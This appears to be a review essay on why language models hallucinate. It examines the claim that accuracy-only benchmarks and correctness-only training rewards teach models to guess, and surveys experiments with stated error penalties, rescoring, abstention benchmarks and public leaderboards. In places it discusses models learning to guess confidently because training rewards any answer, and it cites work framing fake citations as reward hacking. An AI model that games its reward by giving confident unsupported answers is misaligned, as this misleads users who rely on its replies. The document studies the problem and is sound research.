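Hardly anyone types "answer only if you are 75% sure" into a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use in this respect. A model might follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess whenever the prompt doesn't mention one.

The preprint allows for a developer to put a threshold in the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. The model would then use, in ordinary conversations, the skill that the benchmark measures. But an open-rubric score measures only whether a model can adjust its caution. A buyer also needs to know how cautious the model is by default, which SimpleQA's closed format measures despite its faults.

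The three grades are also crude. They treat a date that is one day off the same as one that is a century off, and they have no category for a reply that omits a doubtful detail or asks a question. For "PGGB", asking where the letters came from would probably be the most helpful reply, but a grader would have to mark it as an abstention. The preprint calls this scheme a "false trichotomy" but defends it as better than a false choice between right and wrong. That defense is fair for questions with one short answer but weaker for long replies, in which a model can express doubt about one claim and not about the next.

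### Can a model tell when to abstain?

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a direct rebuttal of the preprint, attributes hallucination to the transformer's design. It argues that a transformer cannot detect when its output lacks a basis in fact. On this view, rewarding abstention would only teach the model that "I don't know" tends to follow certain kinds of question, and it would keep filling gaps with plausible inventions.

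The objection is correct that a scoring rule can't supply knowledge that a model lacks, including knowledge of its own limits. But the evidence conflicts with the claim that models have no usable signal of those limits. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict fairly well which trivia questions they would get right. Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between samples, identifies many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer and on about 9% of those it first declined. The rebuttal may be correct that all of this is pattern-matching, but a pattern that separates known from unknown facts is enough to make abstention useful. The signal may be missing when a model repeats the same misconception every time, and in that case penalizing wrong answers won't help.

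### From the scoreboard to the model

The least certain step in the argument is the claim that benchmarks shape the models themselves. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. They provide no records of such choices and don't compare developers who relied on accuracy with those who didn't. In a talk presenting the preprint, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI wrote in its announcement that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but that most of them encourage guessing.

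The link would be much more direct if developers also used binary grading as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model that earned a point for each correct answer and nothing for an abstention would learn to guess during training, even if no one looked at a leaderboard. The survey covers public benchmarks, not training rewards, so it can't show how often this happens.

The behavior of released models is mixed evidence for the argument. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA and had lower accuracy than its predecessor. Claude Opus 4 abstained on nearly two-thirds of SimpleQA Verified. Evidently, developers sometimes release models that often abstain, despite the pressure to guess. Google's Gemini models fit the argument better because they answer almost everything, but they might also do this if Google simply thought its users preferred answers.

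*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of invented facts but don't separate them by experiment. A model may invent a fact because it can't retrieve the real one, or because training has taught it that any answer is better than none. Separating these causes would require holding the model's knowledge roughly constant and changing only the reward for abstaining.

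## Experiments that change the scoring

If grading encourages models to guess, changing the grading should change how often they guess. Researchers have tested this by stating the penalty for errors in the prompt, rescoring existing benchmarks, or training a model on a different reward. The prompt affects only a finished model's replies and rescoring changes only the scores, while training changes the model itself.

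### Two answers that disagree

For their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues built an experiment around a choice a developer might face about whether to adopt a step that reduces hallucination. In this step, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. In February 2026 the researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without this consistency check.

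The closed-rubric prompt contained only the question. The open-rubric prompt added a scoring rule, expressed as 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, which corresponds to an error penalty of 1, 3 or 9. With a penalty of zero, the model was instructed never to abstain, so for the check it picked the better of its two answers instead.

The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

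| Model | Closed rubric, penalty 0 | Closed rubric, penalty 1 | Open rubric, penalty 0 | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

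The check lowered every model's plain accuracy, which is the closed-rubric score with no penalty. Under the open rubric, it raised every model's score at all four penalties, including 3 and 9. A developer would therefore reject the check if they looked only at plain accuracy, but adopt it if they used open rubrics.

The check's benefits also outweighed its drawbacks for most purposes. The gap between a model's two closed-rubric scores is its share of wrong answers, so the scores show roughly how the check affected each model.

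| Model | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions | Penalty above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |

Part of the result was certain in advance, because a step that can only withhold answers can't, on average, raise the number of right ones. The closed-rubric scores with a penalty of 1 are more informative. The check already improves the score there, although the prompt never mentioned a penalty, so an error penalty is enough to make the check worthwhile whether or not the prompt states it. The open rubric makes a difference at a penalty of zero, where the prompt gives the model a reason to guess and the model can use its second answer to guess better. That procedure differs from abstaining when two answers disagree, so the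 experiment doesn't show that one fixed procedure scores best at every penalty.

Even without the check, stating the rule changed the models' behavior. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5, which had abstained on about a third of the questions, gained nine points of accuracy when the prompt told it to guess. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the stated threshold in all but one case.

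It did not rise enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. Faulty questions may explain some of the shortfall. They make up 3% of SimpleQA, and if the grader marked a perfect model wrong on all of them, it would lose an average of about 0.3 points per question at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as overconfidence. The models may instead judge their chances reasonably well but not apply the threshold in the prompt. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

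The experiment is convincing evidence about incentives, because the same check looks bad under one scoring rule and good under another. It is not evidence that accuracy scores made these models guess in the first place, since all four had finished training before the experiment began and no developer used the scores to choose between versions of a model. The experiment also left out the cost of running the check, which needs two answers and a judgement for every question. A company might reject the check for that reason under any rubric.

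### Does the number in the prompt matter?

Researchers had told models the scoring rules before the study in *Nature*. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and a prompt that listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. The model refused by writing the letter N. The study used four main settings. The break-even confidence below assumes that a refusal scores zero.

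| Points for a right answer | Points for a wrong answer | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 89% |
| 1 | −4 | 80% |
| 4 | −1 | 20% |
| 8 | −1 | 11% |

A model that maximised its score would refuse whenever it was moderately unsure in the first two settings, but never in the last two, where even a blind guess among four options scores better on average than refusing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that the leading models it tested refused more as the penalty grew, but not as often as the scoring required. They chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

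Moon's study is the most thorough test of Kalai and colleagues' proposed wording, though on much smaller models. It tested four open models with three to eight billion parameters, using 12 versions in total from different stages of post-training. The questions came from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure subjects. In the prompt, Moon told each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a set percentage, and explained that abstaining would earn that percentage of the credit for a correct answer.

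Moon added one more line to half of the prompts, instructing the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 questions.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a large effect on abstention, but the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models even abstained slightly less at a 90% threshold than at 50%. A researcher who ran only the 75% prompt with the extra line would see a 91% abstention rate and might conclude that the models were obeying the rule.

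Responses to individual questions were further evidence against that reading. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, unless the number in the prompt changes its confidence in the answer. On average, 13.5% of a model's decisions across five thresholds contained such a reversal, and for one version 40% did. With the extra line there were few reversals, because the models declined nearly every question.

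Moon then supplied the missing probability. The prompt contained the model's earlier answer, the chance that it was correct and the scoring rule, so the model only had to compare two numbers to decide whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average result was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and presented the choice in the abstract. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this comparison (0.46 and 0.31), but their abstention rate on ordinary questions still rose by only about three percentage points as the threshold went from 50% to 90%.

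So at least small models can score badly under a stated penalty for reasons other than overconfidence. This is less of a concern for the Nature experiment than for a test with a single threshold, because the experiment compared several thresholds and found that abstention usually rose with the threshold. Its models were also far more capable. Moon's four fully trained models scored below zero on SimpleQA Verified at thresholds of 75% and 90%, as the leading models had on SimpleQA, but none abstained measurably more at the higher threshold.

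Other results Moon summarises are mixed. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but their behaviour was far from what it required. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. In RiskEval, a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. I-CALM, by Zong and colleagues (2026), found that credit for abstaining had much more effect than the size of the error penalty, although the two are mathematically interchangeable. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) concludes that leading models are "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt.

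Differences in prompt wording may partly explain these disagreements. In Moon's study, stating the 75% rule as point penalties produced 24% abstention, while two paraphrases produced 35% and 10%. Giving the model permission to abstain, with no threshold, produced 55%. Epoch AI tried nine instructions on 12 models before choosing the prompt that nearly eliminated abstention on SimpleQA Verified. That prompt rules out a penalty but also includes a direct request for a guess, so the low abstention rate doesn't show that the models' answers depended on the penalty.

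A program can apply the threshold instead of the model. Moon had the models answer every question, measured P(True), adjusted it to match the actual accuracy, and had a program withhold every answer whose adjusted P(True) was below the threshold. Averaged over the 12 versions, the program let through 46% of the answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the extra line in the prompt, the models themselves had answered 7% to 9% of the questions at every threshold. The program scored clearly better than the models at 50%, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of.

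The program depends entirely on calibration, which varies with the questions. When Moon adjusted P(True) on TriviaQA and then used it on PopQA, the program let through 29% of the answers at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than always abstaining. With the datasets swapped, the program was too cautious but still beat the extra line at a threshold of 50%.

### New marks for old benchmarks

Rescoring is cheaper than any of this, because it needs no new questions. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, added an "I don't know" option to 12 existing multiple-choice benchmarks and scored the probabilities that a model gives to all the options, instead of only its top choice. In its basic form, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

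$$\mathrm{DCS} = (p_c - P_W)(1 - p_{\mathrm{idk}}),$$

where p_c is the probability of the correct answer, P_W is the total probability of the wrong answers and p_idk is the probability of "I don't know". Complete confidence in the right answer scores 1, complete confidence in a wrong one scores −1, and complete abstention scores 0. Optional weights on p_c and P_W let a tester make errors more or less expensive.

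Burns wanted to distinguish between two models with the same accuracy score. Both assign 40% probability to the correct answer. One puts 59% on wrong answers and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong answers and 39% on "I don't know".

| Model's doubt goes mostly to | Calculation | DCS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 | −0.19 |
| "I don't know" | (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 | +0.12 |

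Burns tested six models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. All six scored below zero on half of the benchmarks. The highest score on any benchmark was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. Burns takes the negative scores as a sign of "significant tendencies towards hallucination".

That conclusion is too strong, because the score also penalises justified uncertainty. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assigns 60% to one of four options and divides the other 40% equally among the rest. Its expected DCS is −0.17. If it assigned 100% to the first option instead, its expected score would be 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20. The rule therefore rewards exaggerated confidence. Burns acknowledges that DCS is not a proper scoring rule, and defends this on the grounds that a factual question has one fixed answer and the aim is trustworthy behaviour, not accurate probabilities.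 But a user who needs to know whether an answer is 60% or 99% likely to be right would be worse off with a model that maximised DCS.

The number of options also affects the score. A model that assigns equal probability to every answer scores 0 with two options, −0.50 with four and −0.80 with ten. The results partly follow this pattern.

| Benchmark | Options | DCS for an even spread | Range over the six models |
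|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2 | 0 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Winogrande | 2 | 0 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| MMLU | 4 | −0.50 | −0.34 to 0.19 |
| GPQA | 4 | −0.50 | −0.45 to −0.22 |
| MMLU-Pro | up to 10 | −0.80 | −0.62 to −0.35 |

A score of −0.40 on MMLU-Pro could come from confident errors or from a model with low accuracy whose probabilities reflect it. Some low scores may also reflect the format. Llama 3.2 3B got exactly 0% accuracy on COPA, where each question has two options, and guessing would almost never produce that result. Most likely the model gave "I don't know" the highest probability every time. Burns attributes the result to a failure to understand the instructions.

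DCS still shows how much plain accuracy leaves out. It can't show how a model would respond to a different scoring rule, because none of the six models had been told about the rule or trained on it.

### Questions that nobody could answer

A benchmark can also reward abstention by including questions that a model should decline to answer. Meta's *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. They have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or lack necessary information. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight.

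The researchers made three of the datasets themselves by cutting the background out of problems from GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU, leaving only the final question. They mixed these with the original, answerable versions. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Replies that pointed out a problem or asked for clarification also counted as abstentions.

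The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A model that always abstained would have perfect recall, so the researchers also checked how often models abstained when they should have answered, which was rare.

Results ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Average recall was almost the same for the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, although larger models usually know more. Knowing more facts evidently doesn't help a model notice that a question leaves out necessary information.

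Training models to reason before answering made abstention worse. Two reasoning models, one based on Llama 3.3 70B and the other on Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the original models. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally raised accuracy on reasoning tasks but lowered abstention further. A carefully written system prompt, the hidden instructions given before a conversation, increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

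This looks like what Kalai and colleagues would predict if reasoning training rewards only correct final answers. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that reward. Both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' worked solutions, which nearly always end in an answer and so could also teach a model to answer rather than abstain. Tülu 3 offers a better clue because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that post-training as a whole improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, but that the last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, reduced it.

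Unanswerable questions also test a different skill from SimpleQA. A reader needs no medical knowledge to see that the question about the dog has no answer. A question about an obscure prize does have an answer, and the model must judge whether it knows the answer. A model could improve greatly on one test without improving on the other.

### Training on a different reward

A researcher can test whether a reward causes guessing by training copies of one model on the same questions and changing only the reward. Several recent studies come close to this. Some teach the model to withhold doubtful answers, and others teach it to state accurately how confident it is in them.

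*Honesty over Accuracy* takes the first approach. It keeps the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention but deducts a penalty for a wrong answer. The paper calls this method Reinforced Hesitation and applies it to logic puzzles, mathematics problems and medical questions.

Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, take the second. The model writes an answer and a stated confidence q, and the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

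$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

As with the Brier score alone, the expected reward is highest when the model reports its confidence honestly (q = p). That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table compares the expected rewards for a doubtful answer and a fairly safe one. The version with an error penalty uses a penalty of 3.

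| Reward | Answer with a 20% chance | Answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Correctness with an error penalty of 3 | −2.20 | 0.20 |
| Correctness minus Brier score, honest confidence | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Correctness minus Brier score, 100% stated confidence | −0.60 | 0.60 |

The error penalty makes the model abstain on questions where it is unsure. The Brier term still gives a small reward for guessing, as long as the model labels the guess with an accurate confidence. Whether labeled guesses count as reducing hallucination depends on whether the user reads the label.

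*Honesty over Accuracy* supports the view that the reward matters. Training with different penalties produced models with different levels of caution, even though stating penalties in the prompt had barely affected leading models. The abstentions were useful because a system could pass the declined questions to another model or let the same model try again. Separate models trained for one penalty each did better than a single model that had to adjust to the penalty in the prompt. Moon adds that the specialised models also beat a program that withheld answers below a threshold, at least when penalties were high.

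Adjusting to a stated threshold seems to be the harder skill to teach. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trains it directly, giving the model a requested threshold with every question and using the same scoring rule for training and testing. Moon reports that in another 2025 study, by Wu and colleagues, reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt left the model's decisions insensitive to it. Moon also reports that Che and colleagues (2026) found that under reinforcement learning, a model given the option to abstain can end up always abstaining.

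Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, one of the four open models, more directly, by showing it the right decisions instead of rewarding good ones. The training data had about 2,300 trivia questions, with decisions at thresholds of 50% and 90% taken from the model's own adjusted P(True). After training, the model answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, going from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

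Both versions lost their new caution when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. The model trained on two thresholds went from answering 1% of the questions at a 75% threshold to answering more than 93%, and the version trained on four also went back to 93%. A different base model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned better from the same training and scored above zero at a threshold it hadn't been trained on, so the failure may be specific to OLMo.

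When the same model, OLMo 3, was trained to state its confidence, it learned in two of three runs to report 29% for almost every answer. Its Brier score improved because its earlier reports had been close to 100%, but the nearly constant reports didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration and willingness to abstain can move in opposite directions during training. In all four of Moon's model families, training on human or machine preferences made the models more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by 9 percentage points on average. Their scores under the stated 75% rule, which penalizes errors, improved at the same stage, so whether the models appeared to get better or worse depended on the test.

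Together these studies make it likely that rewarding only correct answers can teach a model to guess, and that penalising errors can teach it to abstain. They don't show how much of the hallucination in commercial assistants comes from such rewards, since that depends on how their developers rewarded them. The tasks also differ from the patternless facts in Kalai and Vempala's theory, because a model can check its answer to a logic puzzle by working through the puzzle again.

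### Wrong answers without a hedge

A model can also express doubt without abstaining, by writing "I think" or "this might be". SimpleQA and most of the tests above give no credit for this. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models hedge without being asked how sure they are.

Five open-weight models received 142 factual questions in two forms. One form was complete, as in a question about which tribe Geronimo led. The other left out the key detail, asking only which tribe "this chief" belonged to. When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the questions and answered the rest. The error rate among their answers was 52%, up from 39% on the complete questions.

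Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers expressed certainty with words such as "definitely". Another 73.2% were mostly plain statements, though some contained weaker qualifiers such as "likely".

Hedges carried a little information about whether an answer was right. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, and a hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged one. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. The models also hedged wrong answers about as often when the question was complete (22%) as when it lacked the key detail (27%). They mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions.

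Both human graders in this study wrongly marked many requests for clarification as errors, so their close agreement hid the mistake. Sadi and colleagues found it in a later check and changed 247 grades, nearly all on incomplete questions.

They note that Kalai and colleagues would expect models developed under accuracy-only tests to guess without a warning. The study can't confirm that such tests caused the guessing, because it didn't change the scoring or compare models with different training. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told every model to answer "accurately and concisely", and leaving out "I think" makes an answer shorter.

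## Error penalties on a public leaderboard

In November 2025, two months after the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a ranking that deducts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind the ranking and cites the preprint's argument as the reason for the penalty. Unlike the experiments in the previous section, which changed the scoring for research purposes, the ranking made the results public to developers and their customers.

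### Questions written by GPT-5

The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other well-regarded sources, whereas people wrote those in SimpleQA. GPT-5 also revised the questions. For example, "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" made sense only to someone with the source open, so the final question names the JavaScript operation that causes the error. GPT-5 removed a question about when the Python documentation was last edited.

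Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure the set was hard enough. So, as with SimpleQA, a low score is poor evidence of how often a model errs in ordinary use. They acknowledge that wording produced by GPT-5 could favour closely related models.

The paper doesn't estimate how many reference answers are wrong, which matters more when a test penalizes mistakes. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect model would have an accuracy of 97%, but would score only 94 after losing a point for each apparent mistake.

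Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each reply one of four grades. It was chosen because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives did. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| Not certain without checking a source | Not attempted |

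The grader's instructions on numerical answers contradict each other. They require a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, then accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. They count 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. The instructions on hedging are clearer. If a model answers that it doesn't know who invented a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the question counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the correct answer.

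### The number missing from the prompt

The main measure in the first version was the Omniscience Index. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect replies, and a abstentions,

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}.$$

The index uses the error penalty that Wei and colleagues had proposed for SimpleQA, set at 1. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero. If a reply can only be right or wrong, answering raises the expected score when the model's confidence is above 50%. Partially correct replies score zero, so where one is possible, answering raises the expected score if the model is more likely to be right than wrong, even if its chance of being right is below 50%.

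The models had no search engine or other tools. The prompt told them to give just the answer, or to say clearly if they didn't know, because that was better than getting the answer wrong. This falls between an open and a closed rubric, because the prompt states that an error is worse than an abstention but not how much worse. The instruction would be just as true with a penalty of 0.1, where the break-even confidence is 9%, or a penalty of 9, where it is 90%. A model that answered as if the penalty were 9 would decline questions on which it was 70% sure, and would give up an average of 0.4 points on each under the actual penalty of 1.

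Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, and only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high), which is GPT-5 set to reason at length, had the best accuracy, 39% each. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. As Artificial Analysis uses the term, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}.$$

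The share of wrong answers is this rate multiplied by the share of replies that were not correct. For GPT-5, that is 81% of 61%, or 49.4%, so its index was about 39 − 49.4 = −10.4. The table shows the same calculation for three other models. For Claude 4.1 Opus, the share of wrong answers comes from its published index.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained | Index |
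|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 have about the same accuracy, but their index scores differ by ten points. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but still scored higher on the index.

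These rankings depend on the size of the penalty. Claude 4.1 Opus beats Grok 4 if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.4 points. If the penalty is more than about 2.1 points, Haiku beats them both.

A program that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the index and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for an error. That would lower the break-even confidence to 33% and put all four models in the table above zero, without making their replies more reliable. The result is better read as a fact about the models, because a calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 50% sure can't expect a negative score. The 33 models below zero were either overconfident or willing to answer when less than 50% sure, and the scores can't be used to tell which because the prompt doesn't state the penalty.

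Small differences in the index mean little. The standard deviation across ten repeated runs was below 0.005, presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which is less than half a point on the published scale. The choice of questions adds a standard error of about one point. Claude's lead over Grok 4 is probably real, but Grok 4 could have scored just above zero by luck.

Among models with published weights, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B had a better index score than several newer models because it guessed less.

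### What the hallucination rate measures

Jackson and colleagues write that the benchmark measures "knowledge calibration", but it doesn't record the model's confidence, so neither the index nor the hallucination rate can measure calibration. Both depend on the model's decisions about when to answer, but only the index scores those decisions by a consistent rule.

A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues considered such behaviour rare, and at launch no model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. By September 2026, however, the model with the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was MiniCPM5-1B, at 1%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it almost certainly achieved this rate by declining nearly all of them.

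Strong models have the opposite problem, because the rate covers only the questions they did not answer correctly. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models differ only in how much they know. Both answer when they are 90% sure and abstain when they are 10% sure.

| Per 100 questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, at 90% confidence | 20 | 90 |
| Right | 18 | 81 |
| Wrong | 2 | 9 |
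| Declined, at 10% confidence | 80 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 2% | 47% |
| Index | 16 | 72 |

Both models make the best possible decisions under a penalty of 1, and each gets one in ten of its answers wrong. Yet the stronger model's hallucination rate is about twenty times the weaker model's, because abstentions count in the rate's denominator and the stronger model has so few of them.

Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused. In the example, the stronger model's 90% confidence in each answer was accurate, so it had no reason to refuse any of the nine questions it got wrong and could not have identified them without the answer key.

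This affects comparisons between real models. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. With an accuracy of about 60%, Opus 5 gave roughly 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 17 for Opus 4.8. If Opus 5 had also given 17, its hallucination rate would still have been about 42%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.8. Nearly half of the apparent increase in hallucination therefore came from Opus 5's higher accuracy.

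The hallucination rate is also easy to misread as the share of all questions a model gets wrong. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The model got about 40% of all questions wrong, which is 88% of the 46% it did not answer correctly.

### Google and Anthropic move in opposite directions

Gemini 3 Pro took first place soon after the launch, with an index of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes the model's lead mainly to accuracy, since Gemini answered far more questions correctly than Grok 4.

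By late April 2026, the error penalty determined which model ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but its index was 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26. GPT-5.5 must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, compared with at most about 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose accuracy was no higher than 56%.

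Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro with no better accuracy, so its gain also came almost entirely from fewer wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues hoped penalties would encourage this kind of change, but a leaderboard can't show whether Google made it because of penalties or for other reasons.

Anthropic's models had done well at launch by abstaining, but its next models guessed more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.

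| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones. On balance, half of its additional answers were right, which is the break-even point for this test, so the index didn't move. The leaderboard therefore created no incentive for or against Anthropic releasing a model that answers more readily. The newer model is better under plain accuracy but worse under a penalty of 3.

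The choice of grading model also affects these scores. Fable 5 scored 40 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it in June, and 43 on its leaderboard in August. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade several of its tests and reported that scores rose slightly as a result. The upgrade may account for some of the three-point increase. In September, only one point separated GPT-6 Astra, in first place, from Fable 5.1.

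### Version 1.1 and the Net Score

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set and renamed the index the Net Score. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that no longer separated models, along with the 600 it had published in 2025. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or contained errors. The new set is harder and most models score lower on it, so Net Scores are not comparable with index scores from the first version.

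The formula and the penalty stayed the same. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page also compares scores on the company's public and private questions. Across 86 models, the average Net Score differed by 0.2 points between the two sets, so outside researchers can use the public questions to estimate a model's overall score.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard at its highest reasoning setting, with a Net Score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The 12-point difference is the percentage of its replies that were wrong. Another 9% were neither correct nor wrong, so its hallucination rate, the share of wrong replies among all those that were not correct, was about 57% (12 out of 21). The table shows how the same replies would score under other penalties.

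| Error penalty | Score per 100 questions | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 0 |
| 1 | 67 | 0 |
| 3 | 79 − 36 = 43 | 0 |
| 9 | 79 − 108 = −29 | 0 |

The model scores higher than a program that never answers as long as the penalty for a mistake is less than about 6.6 points. It might do better under a penalty of 9 if the prompt stated that penalty and the model abstained more. Without such changes, its replies are unsuitable for work where an error does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

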